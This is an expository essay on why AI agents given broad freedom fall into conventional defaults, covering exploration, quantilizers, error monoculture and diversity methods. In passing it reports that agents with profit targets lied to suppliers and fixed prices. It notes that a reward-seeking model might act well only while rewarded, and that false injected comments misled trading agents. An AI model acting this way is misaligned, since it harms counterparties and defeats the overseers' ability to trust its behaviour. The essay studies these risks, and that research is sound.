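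In December, agents from the same company made very similar choices. AI Digest's *Each agent* (2025) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 chose to correspond with people about philosophy, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 set out to empty their inboxes, and two Gemini models built elaborate classifications of bugs, which one of them called an "Atlas of Friction". The organizers had suggested the inbox task as an optional side project, but the two GPT agents made it their main goal.

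By February 2026, much of the agents' work was about the village itself. AI Digest's *Pick your own goal* (2026) describes a handbook that grew from 7 to more than 45 sections in a day, a timeline of 487 past events, and a series of 52 essays on how agents work together, all by Claude Sonnet 4.6. That week's announcement may have encouraged this. It said the village's longest-serving agent was about to retire, and it urged the others to keep acting and not wait.

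Kozobarich, who followed the village as an outside observer, suggests in *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* that agents produce paperwork because an open-ended goal has no clear end, so they substitute signs of progress they can produce themselves. In one brainstorming session, Claude Opus 4 proposed an artwork visible from space, and Gemini reduced it to a scavenger hunt. Within five minutes the agents had added buried time capsules, environmental sensors and an analytics dashboard. Each addition made sense given the previous one, but together they made the project impossible.

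The agents' handbooks, dashboards and audits are conventional work for an office. Most people with a free week and an internet connection would probably choose something else, though nobody has tested this by giving people the village's instructions. The setup also favors this kind of work, because code and documents are the easiest things to make with the agents' tools.

Freedom to choose goals does not seem to be the main cause of agents' conventional choices. In their review of 2025, the AI Village organizers say that OpenAI's agents repeatedly abandoned assigned goals to work on spreadsheets. Kozobarich describes a separate experiment in which the political scientist Andy Hall had agents write a constitution to guide their policy advice. The constitution grew from 200 words to nearly 10,000, and the agents spent more time debating procedure than making policy.

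The habit may also be weaker in newer models. In December 2026, the organizers told the agents to "maximize your own joy". AI Digest's *GPT-5.6 Terra* (2026) reports that Terra built a web page where a click freezes falling snow in midair, and planned "quiet joy browsing" and rest in its notes. It also reports that Terra tends to wait indefinitely when its goal is an open-ended metric, which contrasts sharply with writing 52 essays.

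### When the prompt discourages goals

An agent that does little with its freedom may be following an instruction its owner has forgotten. *OpenLife* (Masumori, Doi and colleagues, 2026) ran six agents for about twelve weeks with long-term memory, internet accounts and a limited computing budget, but no assigned tasks. To measure initiative, the researchers counted a chat message as spontaneous if nobody had written in the previous 15 minutes. At first, almost all the agents' messages were replies.

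The underlying platform's default prompt described the agent as a personal assistant and included the clause "You have no independent goals". In late April 2026, Masumori and colleagues deleted that clause and told the agents that they were artificial life living in the real world. Spontaneous messages then rose steeply and eventually made up most of the total.

The researchers changed several other things during the run, so they can't say how much of the increase came from the new prompt. If the prompt was the cause, neither the early passivity nor the later activity shows whether the models had interests of their own, because an agent told that it is alive has a role to play, just as an assistant does. Even with more initiative, no agent earned enough to cover its costs, and the first income from a self-chosen project was $5 for a book of essays. Masumori and colleagues conclude that models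 are much better at solving problems they are given than at finding problems worth solving.

### How an early result becomes a habit

Part of that weakness may come from too little exploration. The simplest setting for studying exploration is a two-option bandit, a game in which each option gives a reward with a fixed probability that the player doesn't know. The player learns only about the option it picks. Exploring means sometimes picking the option that looks worse, in case the evidence so far is misleading.

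Suppose a shop can display one product in its window each week. Puzzles sell out in 60% of the weeks they are on display and candles in 50% (invented figures). An agent tries each product once, then always displays the one with the better record. There is a 20% chance (0.4 × 0.5) that the puzzles don't sell out in their first week and the candles do. The puzzles' record is then 0%, and the candles' record will always be higher because of that first success, so the agent never displays puzzles again. Over the remaining 48 weeks of a 50-week trial, it can expect 24 sell-out weeks, compared with 28.8 if it displayed puzzles.

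A somewhat longer trial would not fix this. After ten weeks of each product, the candles would still have the better record about 25% of the time. (The figure is higher than 20% because ties are much rarer.) A better approach is to keep returning to neglected options. The upper confidence bound rule, or UCB, does this by giving each option a score and picking the highest:

success rate + √(ln *t* / *n*)

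Here *t* is the number of rounds so far and *n* is the number of times the player has tried that option. Suppose that after five weeks, candles have sold out in two of the four weeks they were tried, and puzzles did not sell out in the one week they were tried. Candles score 0.5 + 0.63 = 1.13 and puzzles score 0 + 1.27 = 1.27, so the player tries puzzles next.

In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?*, Choi, Li and colleagues (2026) gave this problem to GPT-4, GPT-5 and a small Qwen model. In each of 50 rounds, the model passed an arithmetic question to one of two helpers, which answered correctly 60% and 50% of the time. The prompt listed each helper's record, with a note that a helper with few attempts might be underexplored. Over 30 runs, the UCB rule mostly chose the better helper but still tried the other. The models used the better helper almost every time in many runs and hardly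 at all in many others.

GPT-5 explored somewhat more than the other two in several versions of the test, but it had trouble in a more realistic one. When four models answered hard science questions and could consult one another, GPT-5 consulted the small Qwen model in 294 of 297 cases. In another task, ten copies of Qwen each held a different piece of text, and only some of the texts contained the relevant facts. The copies did worse when they chose whom to consult than when the choice was random.

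Choi and colleagues then tested what would help Qwen, using one helper who was right 60% of the time and another who was right 40% of the time. They counted a run as locked in if Qwen chose the worse helper in most of the last ten rounds.

| What the model received | Runs locked in to the worse helper |
|---|---|
| The helpers' records | 50% |
| The records and the UCB formula | 23% |
| UCB scores from a calculator | 0% |

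A player who picked a helper by coin toss and never changed would also get locked in 50% of the time. The model chose well when it was shown the scores, so it could follow an exploration rule even though it did not reliably apply one by itself. All these remedies supply the rule from outside, and this experiment did not test training a model to explore instead.

These results make it less likely that broad mandates cause early settling, because the models committed too soon even with a clear task and a reminder to explore. But a broad mandate gives an agent more choices to settle on, and its first choice is likely to be its default. An agent that opens a gift shop and does passably may never find out what a repair shop would have earned, so a default that began as a slight preference could last for years.

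Unlucky results can't explain every case. An agent that picks the option with the best record so far would drop one that keeps failing once another has worked, but Claude kept choosing the first potion on the list. Its context was full of its own earlier choices, and it may simply have continued the pattern. When the AI Village organizers had agents play online games without a group chat, the agents similarly stayed with whichever game they happened to find first.

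### One model, several histories

To compare whole patterns of behavior, Molinaro and colleagues combined all their measures and calculated how far each run of the potion game was from the most similar person. Every model's runs were farther from the nearest person than people were from the nearest other person. This was true even of Gemini, which resembled people on several individual measures. So the models were not each behaving like a different kind of person, at least not like any of the 175 in the sample.

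The models also behaved differently from one another, which is evidence against a single default that all models follow when given free choice. Given the same freedom, GPT-5 brewed one potion and built projects, while Gemini learned all the recipes and examined itself. Models from different companies often give the same answer when asked for a single word. A prompt such as "Name a tree" has a stock answer that is common in all the models' training data, but "do what you want" may have no equally obvious answer. An owner who dislikes the goals one agent chooses may therefore get quite different ones by switching to another model.

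Experience can make agents diverge even when they run on the same model. In OpenLife, sami and uro both ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, but sami mainly wrote essays while uro composed more than a thousand pieces of music. Masumori and colleagues found that the work the six agents produced on their own became easier to tell apart during the first weeks, although their chat messages stayed similar. Each agent's memory fed into its next session, so a small early difference could grow.

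AI Village is weaker evidence about models than it appears because it has only one copy of each, with one accumulated memory. Its organizers say they can't separate the model's effect on behavior from that of its past. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for instance, had recorded so many supposed bugs in its memory that it came to expect more. Starting ten fresh copies of each model on the same free week would show how much of the behavior belongs to the model. Giving ten people the same computers and the same message would provide the human comparison that all the task-free experiments lack.

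## What conventional defaults mean for risk

An agent that spends a free week writing handbooks and building dashboards wastes its time but does little harm. If capable agents keep making such conventional choices, they may be safer as a result. But a default can also be harmful, and every agent that shares it can then cause the same harm.

### The case for ordinary behavior

No owner can list everything an agent must not do. The instruction "Open a shop and make a profit" doesn't explicitly forbid forging invoices or burning down a competitor's shop. An agent that cared only about profit would avoid these things only if they were unprofitable. But shopkeepers hardly ever do them, so an agent that chooses as shopkeepers do will hardly ever do them either, even if nobody forbids them.

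Extreme plans also tend to need several unusual steps. If a plan has five independent steps, each of which people take 1% of the time, an agent that copies people will complete it once in ten billion attempts. A model whose training has sharpened its preference for typical choices will complete it even less often.

Jessica Taylor (2016) turned this idea into a design with a guarantee, called a quantilizer. Taylor was then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose *New paper* (2015) summarizes the work. A quantilizer starts from a base distribution, such as the actions people take, weighted by how often they take them. It ranks these actions by expected utility, keeps the top-ranked ones that together make up a fraction *q* of the distribution, and picks one of them at random in proportion to its original probability.

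In the three-shop example, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.5 keeps the repair shop (20% of founders) and the café (30%). It opens a repair shop 40% of the time and a café 60% of the time. Its mean regret is $9,000, compared with $17,000 for the founders. With *q* = 1 it would copy the founders. As *q* approaches zero, it becomes a maximizer limited to things founders actually do.

Keeping a fraction *q* of the distribution multiplies the share of each remaining action by at most 1/*q*:

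Q(a) ≤ D(a) / q

Here D(a) is the action's share in the base distribution and Q(a) is its share under the quantilizer. Expected harm therefore also rises by a factor of at most 1/*q*. As an invented example, suppose people take a harmful action once in a million decisions, and it does $10 million of damage each time. Their expected damage is $10 per decision. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 takes the action at most once in 10,000 decisions, so its expected damage is at most $1,000 per decision. A maximizer that ranked the action first would take it every time.

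The guarantee is weaker for an agent that makes many decisions. If the chance of such an action is one in 10,000 per decision, the chance of at least one in 1,000 independent decisions is about 10%. An agent that makes dozens of decisions a day will reach 1,000 in about a month. MIRI notes that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games, and that much depends on the choice of base distribution.

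The guarantee also assumes that ordinary behavior contains little hidden harm. *When to use quantilization* argues that people who write down a goal may forget some dangers, but they shouldn't forget the mistakes they often make themselves. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) adds that the unstated benefits of actions must have an upper limit. Otherwise, huge benefits from some ordinary actions could mask huge harms from others, and the quantilizer might keep only the harmful ones.

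Carey tested the idea in three simple games with flawed scores. In one, the score rewarded a hopping robot for leaning forward, although the real aim was to travel without falling. Agents that maximized the flawed scores did badly by the real measure in all three games, and the quantilizers did better. But only one quantilizer, in the robot game, clearly beat an agent that imitated the human demonstrations. In the other two games, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than the imitating agent.

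### Could mode collapse help?

Today's agents are not quantilizers, but *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) suggests that mode collapse might be desirable for safety. The paper considers using language models to predict what careful people, such as safety researchers, would write. A model that often produced text no person would write could be a serious problem for that plan.

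The argument depends on what each kind of training penalizes. Training on prediction penalizes a model for giving too little probability to what people write, but barely penalizes it for giving a little probability to text that nobody would write. If a base model gives such text 1% of its probability, its average loss rises by only about 0.01, yet it has a 63% chance of producing such text at least once in 100 replies. RLHF scores the model's own replies, so each strange one can lower its reward. The trained model may then leave out many things people say, but it should also say fewer things that people never would.

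The argument treats human approval as a measure of what people would say, but raters can also approve of flattery or confident mistakes. Hubinger and colleagues are unsure whether RLHF leaves a model that predicts people or produces an agent that pursues reward, possibly through deception. A reward-seeking agent might act conventionally only while that earned it reward, so its conventional behavior in tests would be weak evidence of what it would do later.

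### Common harms and explicit targets

Unlike a quantilizer, a sharpened model favors common actions without ranking them by how well they work. This makes rare harms rarer but can make common harms more common. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 60% of small shops store customers' details carelessly, 40% store them securely, and one in a million sells them to criminals. The table applies the sharpening formula from the account of typicality bias, assuming that raters see no difference in merit among the three practices.

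| What happens to the details | People | Sharpened, γ = 2 | Sharpened, γ = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careless storage | 60% | 69% | 92% |
| Secure storage | 40% | 31% | 8% |
| Sale to criminals | 1 in a million | 2 in a trillion | practically never |

The missing login limits in the programs that Claude Code and Codex built are a real example of a common harm. A quantilizer's guarantee would not help with careless storage either, because its upper bound, 60% divided by 0.01, is far above 100%. But if the quantilizer's goal included security, its ranking would shift it toward secure storage, a correction that sharpening lacks.

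Sharpening alone does have a limit of its own. It multiplies the share of the most common option by more than that of any other, and that share can't exceed 100%. In this example, expected harm can therefore rise by a factor of at most 1/0.6, or about 1.7. (The limit is much looser for long plans, where even the likeliest wording has a tiny probability.)

Differences in reward remove this protection. With β at 0.1, training multiplies the odds of an action by about 22,000 if it earns 1 more unit of reward than the alternatives, so a one-in-a-million action becomes a 2% action. If it earns 2 more units, the trained model takes it 99.8% of the time. The quantilizer in the earlier example would take it at most 0.01% of the time, however high its score. Hubinger and colleagues recommend limiting the reward because this also limits how far training can move the model from its starting distribution.

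An instruction can also override a default, without further training. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, Bin Tareaf (2026) had pairs of agents play ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both betray. By default, Gemma 2 and Qwen3-8B cooperated in every round. When the prompt gave them a self-interested persona, neither model ever cooperated.

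The simulated vending businesses fit this pattern, because agents with an explicit profit target lied to suppliers and fixed prices. Defaults apply only to what the instructions leave unspecified. An owner who has watched an agent run a shop politely for months has therefore learned little about how it would behave if told to double the profit by Friday.

### One hundred agents

If many agents share a default, they may all fail at once. Suppose a city has 100 shops, each run by an agent with a 5% chance of a serious failure this year. The average is five failures in any case, but the chance of a disaster depends on whether the agents fail together. The middle row below assumes that the shops use five models with 20 agents on each, that all the agents on one model fail together, and that the models fail independently.

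| | Average failures | No failures | At least 20 failures | At least 50 failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All agents independent | 5 | 0.6% | 1 in 10 million | practically never |
| Five models, 20 agents each | 5 | 77% | 23% | 0.1% |
| One model for all | 5 | 95% | 5% | 5% |

In the city with one model, no shops fail in most years, so its record looks excellent until the year all 100 fail. With five models, a year in which at least 20 shops fail is more likely, but a year in which at least half fail is much rarer. This is a good trade if harm grows faster than the number of failures, as it does with bakeries, because customers can go elsewhere when a few close but not when all do.

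Real agents fall somewhere between these cases. Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, had ten copies of Llama 3.1 8B bet on which of two answers to a question was true. They measured the correlation ρ between the copies' errors, which is 0 if errors are independent and 1 if the copies always fail together. They then converted it into an effective number of independent forecasters:

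N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

Copies of the same model had a correlation of 0.70, so the ten agents were equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones. Adding more copies would barely raise that number, because it can't exceed 1/0.70, which is also about 1.4. Pairs of different models had a correlation of 0.40, and ten agents with that correlation would be equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones.

Preference training with DPO raised the correlation between errors made by copies of the 70B Tülu 3 model from 0.47 after supervised fine-tuning to 0.75, while forecasting accuracy rose from 68% to 78%. In Parikh's census, by contrast, DPO slightly reduced how often a Tülu 3 model gave the most common one-word answer, so agreement on words and agreement on errors need not change together.

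Models from different companies share errors too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measures how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. According to Begin and colleagues, the study covers more than 350 models and finds that correlated errors are widespread and increase with capability. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions.

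Those forecasting figures probably overstate the problem. Each error is the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every forecaster. Two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would therefore have perfectly correlated errors, even if neither had learned anything from the other or made an avoidable mistake. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) similarly argues that any two models will tend to fail on hard questions and succeed on easy ones, so measured monoculture depends on whether the baseline accounts for difficulty. This objection also applies to Begin and colleagues' results, especially because their questions came from a test built around popular misconceptions. People might make correlated errors on that test too, but the study had no human comparison group. However, difficulty doesn't readily explain why correlation rose after DPO, since the questions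 stayed the same.

### Who bears the cost

Decision-makers who choose the same way can cause harm even when nothing goes badly wrong. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) prove in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that two firms can each be right to adopt the same, more accurate hiring algorithm and still hire worse employees overall.

To see how, suppose two shops want the one good bookkeeper among three applicants. They hire in random order, and each takes the applicant it ranks highest among those left. Each shop's own reviewer ranks the good bookkeeper first 50% of the time, second 30% and third 20%. A shared algorithm is slightly better, at 53%, 28% and 19%. (These figures are invented.)

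With separate reviewers, the first shop hires the good bookkeeper half the time. If it misses her, the second shop's reviewer ranks her above the other remaining applicant 65% of the time (50% plus half of 30%). One of the shops therefore hires her 82.5% of the time. If both use the algorithm, they hire its top two applicants, who include her only 81% of the time, because the second shop no longer provides a second opinion. Yet whatever its rival does, each shop is more likely to hire her if it uses the algorithm, so both will adopt it.

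The loss here is only 1.5 percentage points. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) derives a limit on such losses in its own model of a hiring market and concludes that monoculture there does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare.

A small average loss can still be serious for the people who bear it. In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) use the ratio of how often every decision-maker fails the same individual to how often this would happen if their failures were independent. If three employers each wrongly reject 20% of good applicants and their errors are independent, all three will reject 0.8% of those applicants. If they use the same system, all three will reject 20%, and the ratio is 25.

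Bommasani and colleagues found that systems trained on the same data reliably had higher ratios. Results were mixed for systems that shared an underlying model, because much depended on how developers adapted it. Training only a simple final layer on top of the shared model led to more uniform failures than fine-tuning did. The underlying models, CLIP and RoBERTa, are much older than today's agents. The finding therefore suggests only that two companies that build on one model won't necessarily make all the same mistakes.

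### What a mix of models can diversify

One possible remedy is to use several models. Bin Tareaf's benchmark, from August 2026, compares 12 small models with downloadable weights in five kinds of social and economic games. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperation rates usually varied little between runs of the same model, with a standard deviation of at most 8 percentage points for ten of the 12 models. They varied much more between models, with averages from 0% to 100% and a standard deviation of 36 points.

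A city whose agents all ran on one of these models could therefore be almost entirely cooperative or almost entirely uncooperative, depending on the model. A mix of models would make such extremes less likely and would also protect against some models' sensitivity to how the choice is presented. Listing the two possible actions in the opposite order cut Qwen3-14B's cooperation by 58 points and Llama 3.1's by 40. But only 8 of 71 comparisons of such changes across three of the games showed a significant shift, so a formatting change that affected one model would probably leave many of the others unaffected.

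Changing what the agents were told had much broader effects, with significant shifts in 56 of 111 comparisons. If every owner copies an instruction from the same guide, it could therefore shift many models at once, though not always in the same direction.

Mixing models can't remove a tendency that most of them share. In another game, where players repeatedly decide how much to pay into a common pot, people usually pay in less as the game goes on, but contributions clearly fell for only one of the 11 models with enough data. In the prisoner's dilemma, people cooperate in about 20 to 50% of rounds, while ten of the models cooperated in at least 73% and the other two in at most 7%. A suitable mix could therefore match the human average even if none of its agents behaved like a person. These results also weaken the argument that agents will be safe because they behave like ordinary people, at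 least for small models, because a model can be highly consistent without being close to human norms.

More capable models may be harder to diversify. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, gave seven models 64 trading scenarios. They removed the part of each model's trades that responded to the gap between price and fair value, then measured how strongly the remainders were correlated. If that remainder has variance σ² for each of *N* agents, with an average correlation of ρ, the variance of the agents' average is

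(1 − ρ)σ² / N + ρσ²

Adding agents shrinks the first term but not the second. With these models, the second term was about half of a single model's variance, so even an unlimited mix would remove only about half of that variance. The correlation was higher between more capable models, and sharing a provider made no significant difference, so buying from several companies might diversify less than an owner expects. But the 21 pairs came from only seven models, so the trend with capability is less certain than its significance tests imply. The remainders also include sensible responses to market news, so they are not all errors.

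### Predictable to whom?

A consistent agent is easier to supervise. Testing one copy provides a lot of information about thousands of others, and an unusual action stands out. If a monitor flags every departure from the default, an agent that departs from it in 5% of 1,000 decisions triggers 50 flags, few enough for a person to read, while one that does so in 30% triggers 300. But such a monitor will miss any harm in the default itself, such as the missing login limits. If the monitor is the same model as the agent, it may also fail to identify the omission as a fault.

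Consistency also helps an attacker, who can find a weakness in one copy and use it on the rest. Ross and colleagues came close to testing this in a simulated market where language models traded alongside random traders. Normally, prices followed fair value more closely as the models' share of the market grew. The researchers then gave every agent eight comments per round claiming that the stated fair value was 25 to 30% too high. When only language models were trading, the average pricing error rose to five to seven times the baseline. The share of orders that moved the price in the right direction fell from 100% under neutral commentary to between 42 and 68% under the false commentary, depending on the model.

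The comments also told agents to trade on the lower estimate, so the experiment partly measures obedience. Each market contained only one model, and each condition had only three runs. No attacker traded against the agents, so the study doesn't show that anyone could have profited. It does show that agreement between agents can be useful while their shared information is right and harmful once it is wrong.

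There is much less evidence from real-world use. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on how insurers might cover losses from AI agents, notes that security researchers found most of the documented vulnerabilities and that attackers had not exploited them at scale. Researchers have observed correlated errors, shared omissions in code and misconduct under profit targets in tests and simulations, but a mass failure caused by a shared default is still a prediction.

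Two other risks also rest mainly on argument. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that agents built on one model will be worse at catching one another's mistakes. Begin and colleagues' ten-agent market was slightly less accurate than a single agent (67.6% against 70.2%), which is consistent with that warning, but the difference is within the margin of error. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) warns that agents from different firms may converge on the same strategy without any agreement. It contrasts this with correlated behavior by people, which it describes as always intentional. That contrast is too sharp, since people can also converge without coordinating, as when several founders independently open gift shops on the same street.

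The safety benefit of conventional defaults is also untested. To measure it, researchers could give many models the same broad mandate in a simulated business, score how conventional each model's choices are, and count serious harms separately from minor ones. If conventional defaults do reduce risk, the more conventional models should cause fewer serious harms, and this should still hold when the mandate includes a profit target.

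## When conventional choices cost usefulness, and how to get others

An agent that avoids unusual plans may do less harm, but it may also earn its owner less. How much less it earns depends largely on whether it can try several options and drop the ones that fail.

### What variety is worth

Suppose a typical option always yields 10, while an unusual one has a 10% chance of yielding 60 and otherwise yields nothing. The unusual option is worth 6 on average, so an agent making a single, irreversible decision should take the typical one. Signing a three-year lease is close to such a decision.

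If the agent can cheaply try 20 unusual options and keep the best, the chance that all of them fail is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, so the average payoff is about 53. Even two free trials would beat the typical option, with an average of 11.4. If trials cost money and the typical option remains available, each further trial has a 10% chance of gaining 50, which adds 5 on average. The agent should keep trying until one succeeds, as long as a trial costs less than 5.

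The trials help only if the options really differ and the agent can recognize a success.

| Unusual options | Average payoff |
|---|---|
| One option | 6 |
| 20 different options, every success recognized | 52.7 |
| 20 proposals with only three different ideas among them | 16.3 |
| 20 different options, but a tenth of the failures look like successes | 31.1 |
| 20 different options, no way to tell which succeeded | 6 |

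Mode collapse causes the problem in the third row. An agent that proposes 20 shops may have only three different ideas under 20 names. The fourth row assumes that the agent picks at random among the options that seem to have worked.

Conventional defaults therefore reduce usefulness most where trials are easy to run and results come quickly, as with window displays or code that has automated tests. They reduce it less where the agent gets only one attempt. But this example assumes that unusual options are worse on average. The repair shop in the three-shop example was the rarest concept and the best, so an agent that knew the profits should have opened it without a trial.

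Results in mathematics show that conventional defaults don't limit what models can find. On December 2, 2026, Anthropic released a proof by an internal Claude model that settles the invariant subspace problem. In finite dimensions, every complex linear transformation maps some line to itself, as Matemáticas y sus fronteras' *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (2026) explains. Mathematicians had wondered for decades whether every bounded transformation of an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space similarly preserves some smaller closed subspace. Claude constructed one that doesn't, and the formal version passed three independent proof checkers in Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026). In July, Claude Fable 5 had found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a decades-old idea that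 mathematicians believed to be true, according to Smithsonian magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*. Proofs can be checked, so a failed attempt wastes little more than computing time. Conventional expectations can still hold a model back. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reports that a research model doubted its own progress on a problem related to the Riemann hypothesis, and reached the result after some encouraging prompts.

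### Stating criteria and constraints

The simplest remedy is to tell the agent how to judge its options, either with a criterion that ranks them, such as "the highest yearly profit after rent", or with a constraint that rules some out, such as "no cooking, because the lease forbids it". The owner can give either one without knowing which shop is best.

How well guidance works seems to depend on how specific it is. Added facts settled Hou and Tang's puzzles, and coding agents followed existing code over their defaults, but asking models to weigh pros and cons barely changed their strategy advice. Asking them to estimate each option's profit from local rents and prices should help more, because the estimates can contradict the default. No experiment has compared these kinds of guidance on the same business decision.

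An explicit goal can also lead an agent to use unacceptable means. Agents running simulated shops with an explicit profit target lied to suppliers and fixed prices, so a brief that makes the goal more specific should also limit how the agent may pursue it.

### Asking for something different

An owner could also just ask for originality. Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on 15 models and 12 topics, with 50 replies for each combination of model, topic and wording. They compared the plain request "Write a metaphor about" a topic with five alternatives that they had chosen in advance:

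- a request for a "creative" metaphor
- a request for an original, memorable metaphor without clichés
- a suggestion to draw on an unexpected domain
- a role as a poet known for startling imagery
- an instruction to consider what most language models would write, then do something else

All five wordings increased variety on most measures based on embeddings. The poet role had the largest effect, raising the effective rank of the pooled replies (roughly the number of independent directions in which their embeddings vary) from 44 to 120. Longer replies can't explain this, because the poet role produced the shortest ones.

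The effect on ideas was smaller. Among replies that a model could sort by main idea, the most common idea's share fell from 48% to about 35% under the strongest wordings. The effective number of ideas rose from 3.3 to 4.0, which was not statistically significant. The share of replies that the model could not sort rose from 20% to between 39% and 45%, so the comparison may miss some new ideas. Schaeffer and colleagues did not determine whether the metaphors were better.

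The experiment is also evidence against the argument that only developers can fix the problem. Jiang and colleagues tried min-p, a sampling method meant to increase variety, found that most replies stayed similar, and concluded that developers need to change how they train models. But when Schaeffer and colleagues reviewed the human ratings that min-p's inventors had collected, they found no sign that the method increases variety, so its failure is weak evidence about what prompts can do.

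Asking for "an original concept" for a shop might produce the same few concepts in fresher wording. Telling an agent to avoid what other models would choose may only lead it to their shared second choice, as in Parikh's census.

### Asking for several options with probabilities

Zhang and colleagues proposed verbalized sampling to counter the narrowing that they trace to typicality bias. The user asks for several answers, each with a probability, and then draws one or considers them all. A gift shop may be the most likely reply to a request for one shop, but the most likely reply to a request for five is a list, which has to consist mostly of other kinds of shop.

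The list may matter more than the probabilities. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) uses simple questions to compare the method with a plain request for all possible answers. The table shows the share of possible answers each model covered when allowed up to 100 answers.

| Request | Llama 8B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| All answers | 92% | 93% |
| All answers, with probabilities | 94% | 87% |
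| Original verbalized sampling prompt | 89% | 78% |

Asking for probabilities helped one model slightly and hurt the other. The questions had a limited set of answers, so the method might do better on a story or a business plan.

Prompting also doesn't recover all the available variety. *Not All Layers Need Tuning* (2026) applied verbalized sampling to assistants with some layers restored to an earlier state. With the same prompt, these models gave more varied answers than the unmodified ones and remained highly accurate.

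Agents have a further difficulty because they often search for information before they decide. *DIVERGE* (2026) studies how models answer open-ended questions using retrieved documents, and reports that simply adding diversity prompts gave unsatisfactory results. If every article an agent finds recommends the same three kinds of shop, asking it for ten options may just produce variations on those three.

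A 40% probability next to "gift shop" is at best an estimate of how likely the model is to give that answer, not of the shop's chance of making a profit. An agent that lists five concepts and opens the one with the highest probability is therefore choosing its default again.

### Training for variety

Developers can train models to vary their replies, so that users don't have to ask for variety. In ordinary preference training, a model learns to prefer the highest-scoring reply in a pool to the lowest-scoring one. In *Diverse Preference Optimization*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) instead use a reward model's scores to select a group of replies near the top of the pool and another near the bottom. They then train the model to prefer the rarest reply in the top group to the most common one in the bottom group.

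They tested this on Llama 3.1 8B, which named more than 10% of its invented characters Astrid. They had each version of the model invent 10,000 characters and counted the distinct first names, cities and occupations. On average, distinct values made up 24% of the total before training, 9% after ordinary DPO on replies generated during training, and 54% after the same kind of training with their pairs. The reward model's quality scores were about the same. In a task that involved listing five words for a story, the method gave 74.6% more variety than DPO, with 6.4% lower quality.

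Accepting replies further from the top score increased variety but eventually lowered quality, as measured only by a reward model. If that model gives familiar text higher scores, it may exclude good unusual replies before the method can select them.

Soft Preference Learning, the method that Slocum and colleagues propose, changes the KL penalty instead. The penalty is the difference between two quantities. One is the cross-entropy, the average of −log π_ref(y), which is high when the model gives replies that the reference model found unlikely. The other is the entropy, the average of −log π(y), which is high when the model's replies vary. Ordinary training weights both by β. Soft Preference Learning gives the entropy its own weight, here called λ, and the optimum becomes

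π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(β/λ) · exp(r(y)/λ)

If λ equals β, this is the usual formula. A larger λ spreads out the probabilities. Setting λ to 0.6 would restore the 50/30/20 split in the earlier example, where typicality bias raised the gift shop's share to 95%.

The method would also weaken the influence of real quality. A lead of 0.1 in true reward would multiply a shop's odds by 1.2, compared with 2.7 under ordinary training. The model would choose other options more often, but the order of its preferences would not change. The repair shop would still need the same lead in true reward to be chosen as often as the gift shop.

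Raising the ordinary sampling temperature also spreads out the probabilities, but token by token, which damages the text. In Slocum and colleagues' example, a DPO-trained model's stories turned into strings of non-words at a temperature of 1.4, while stories from a model trained with a comparable spread over whole replies stayed readable.

*Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) describes a third method, mode-conditioned reinforcement learning. During training, the model answers each request six times, each time with a system prompt that assigns it a different numbered role. Every reply earns a reward for quality. A reply that passes a quality threshold also earns a reward for how far its meaning is from the closest of the other five. The threshold comes from the original model's replies to the same request. After training, a user can prompt several roles to get varied answers, or leave out the role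 to get an ordinary one.

The name comes from a test with the request "Name a shade of blue". In 100 replies, the trained version of Qwen3-8B gave 40 different shades, and the original gave 18. When the model was given no role, training raised its average accuracy on seven general tests from 63% to 73%, so ordinary answers did not get worse.

The method barely increased variety on one of the tasks closest to open-ended research, proposing the next paper from a set of earlier ones, and the average quality score fell from 4.25 to 3.96. A version that reasoned before answering was far more varied, but its quality on a test of novelty fell from 4.90 to 3.39. When the researchers trained for variety alone, without the quality reward, accuracy under the numbered roles collapsed.

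### Can instructions still move a model?

Changing the prompt works only if the model can follow an instruction to depart from its default. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) tested whether training can remove this ability. Their questions about everyday decisions had two reasonable answers, such as one that puts the individual first and one that puts the group first. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 to prefer one side.

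Early in the first pass through the training data, the models already chose the trained side by default on nearly all new questions. At first they could still take the other side if the prompt described it and told them to follow it. As training continued, they increasingly gave the trained answer whatever the instruction. This also happened on topics that the training had left out, and with DPO and RLHF as well as supervised fine-tuning. The models kept the ability to take the other side longer when they answered in their own words, but it still declined.

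A model might fail to follow such an instruction because it resists or because it can no longer identify which answer fits. Dierking and colleagues tested whether the models could tell which of the two answers expressed a given view. In most cases where a model could not follow the instruction, it also failed this test. The researchers then trained the final Llama models on these recognition questions. After a small number of updates, the models recognized and followed either view on more than 90% of new questions, up from nearly zero, while largely keeping their trained default.

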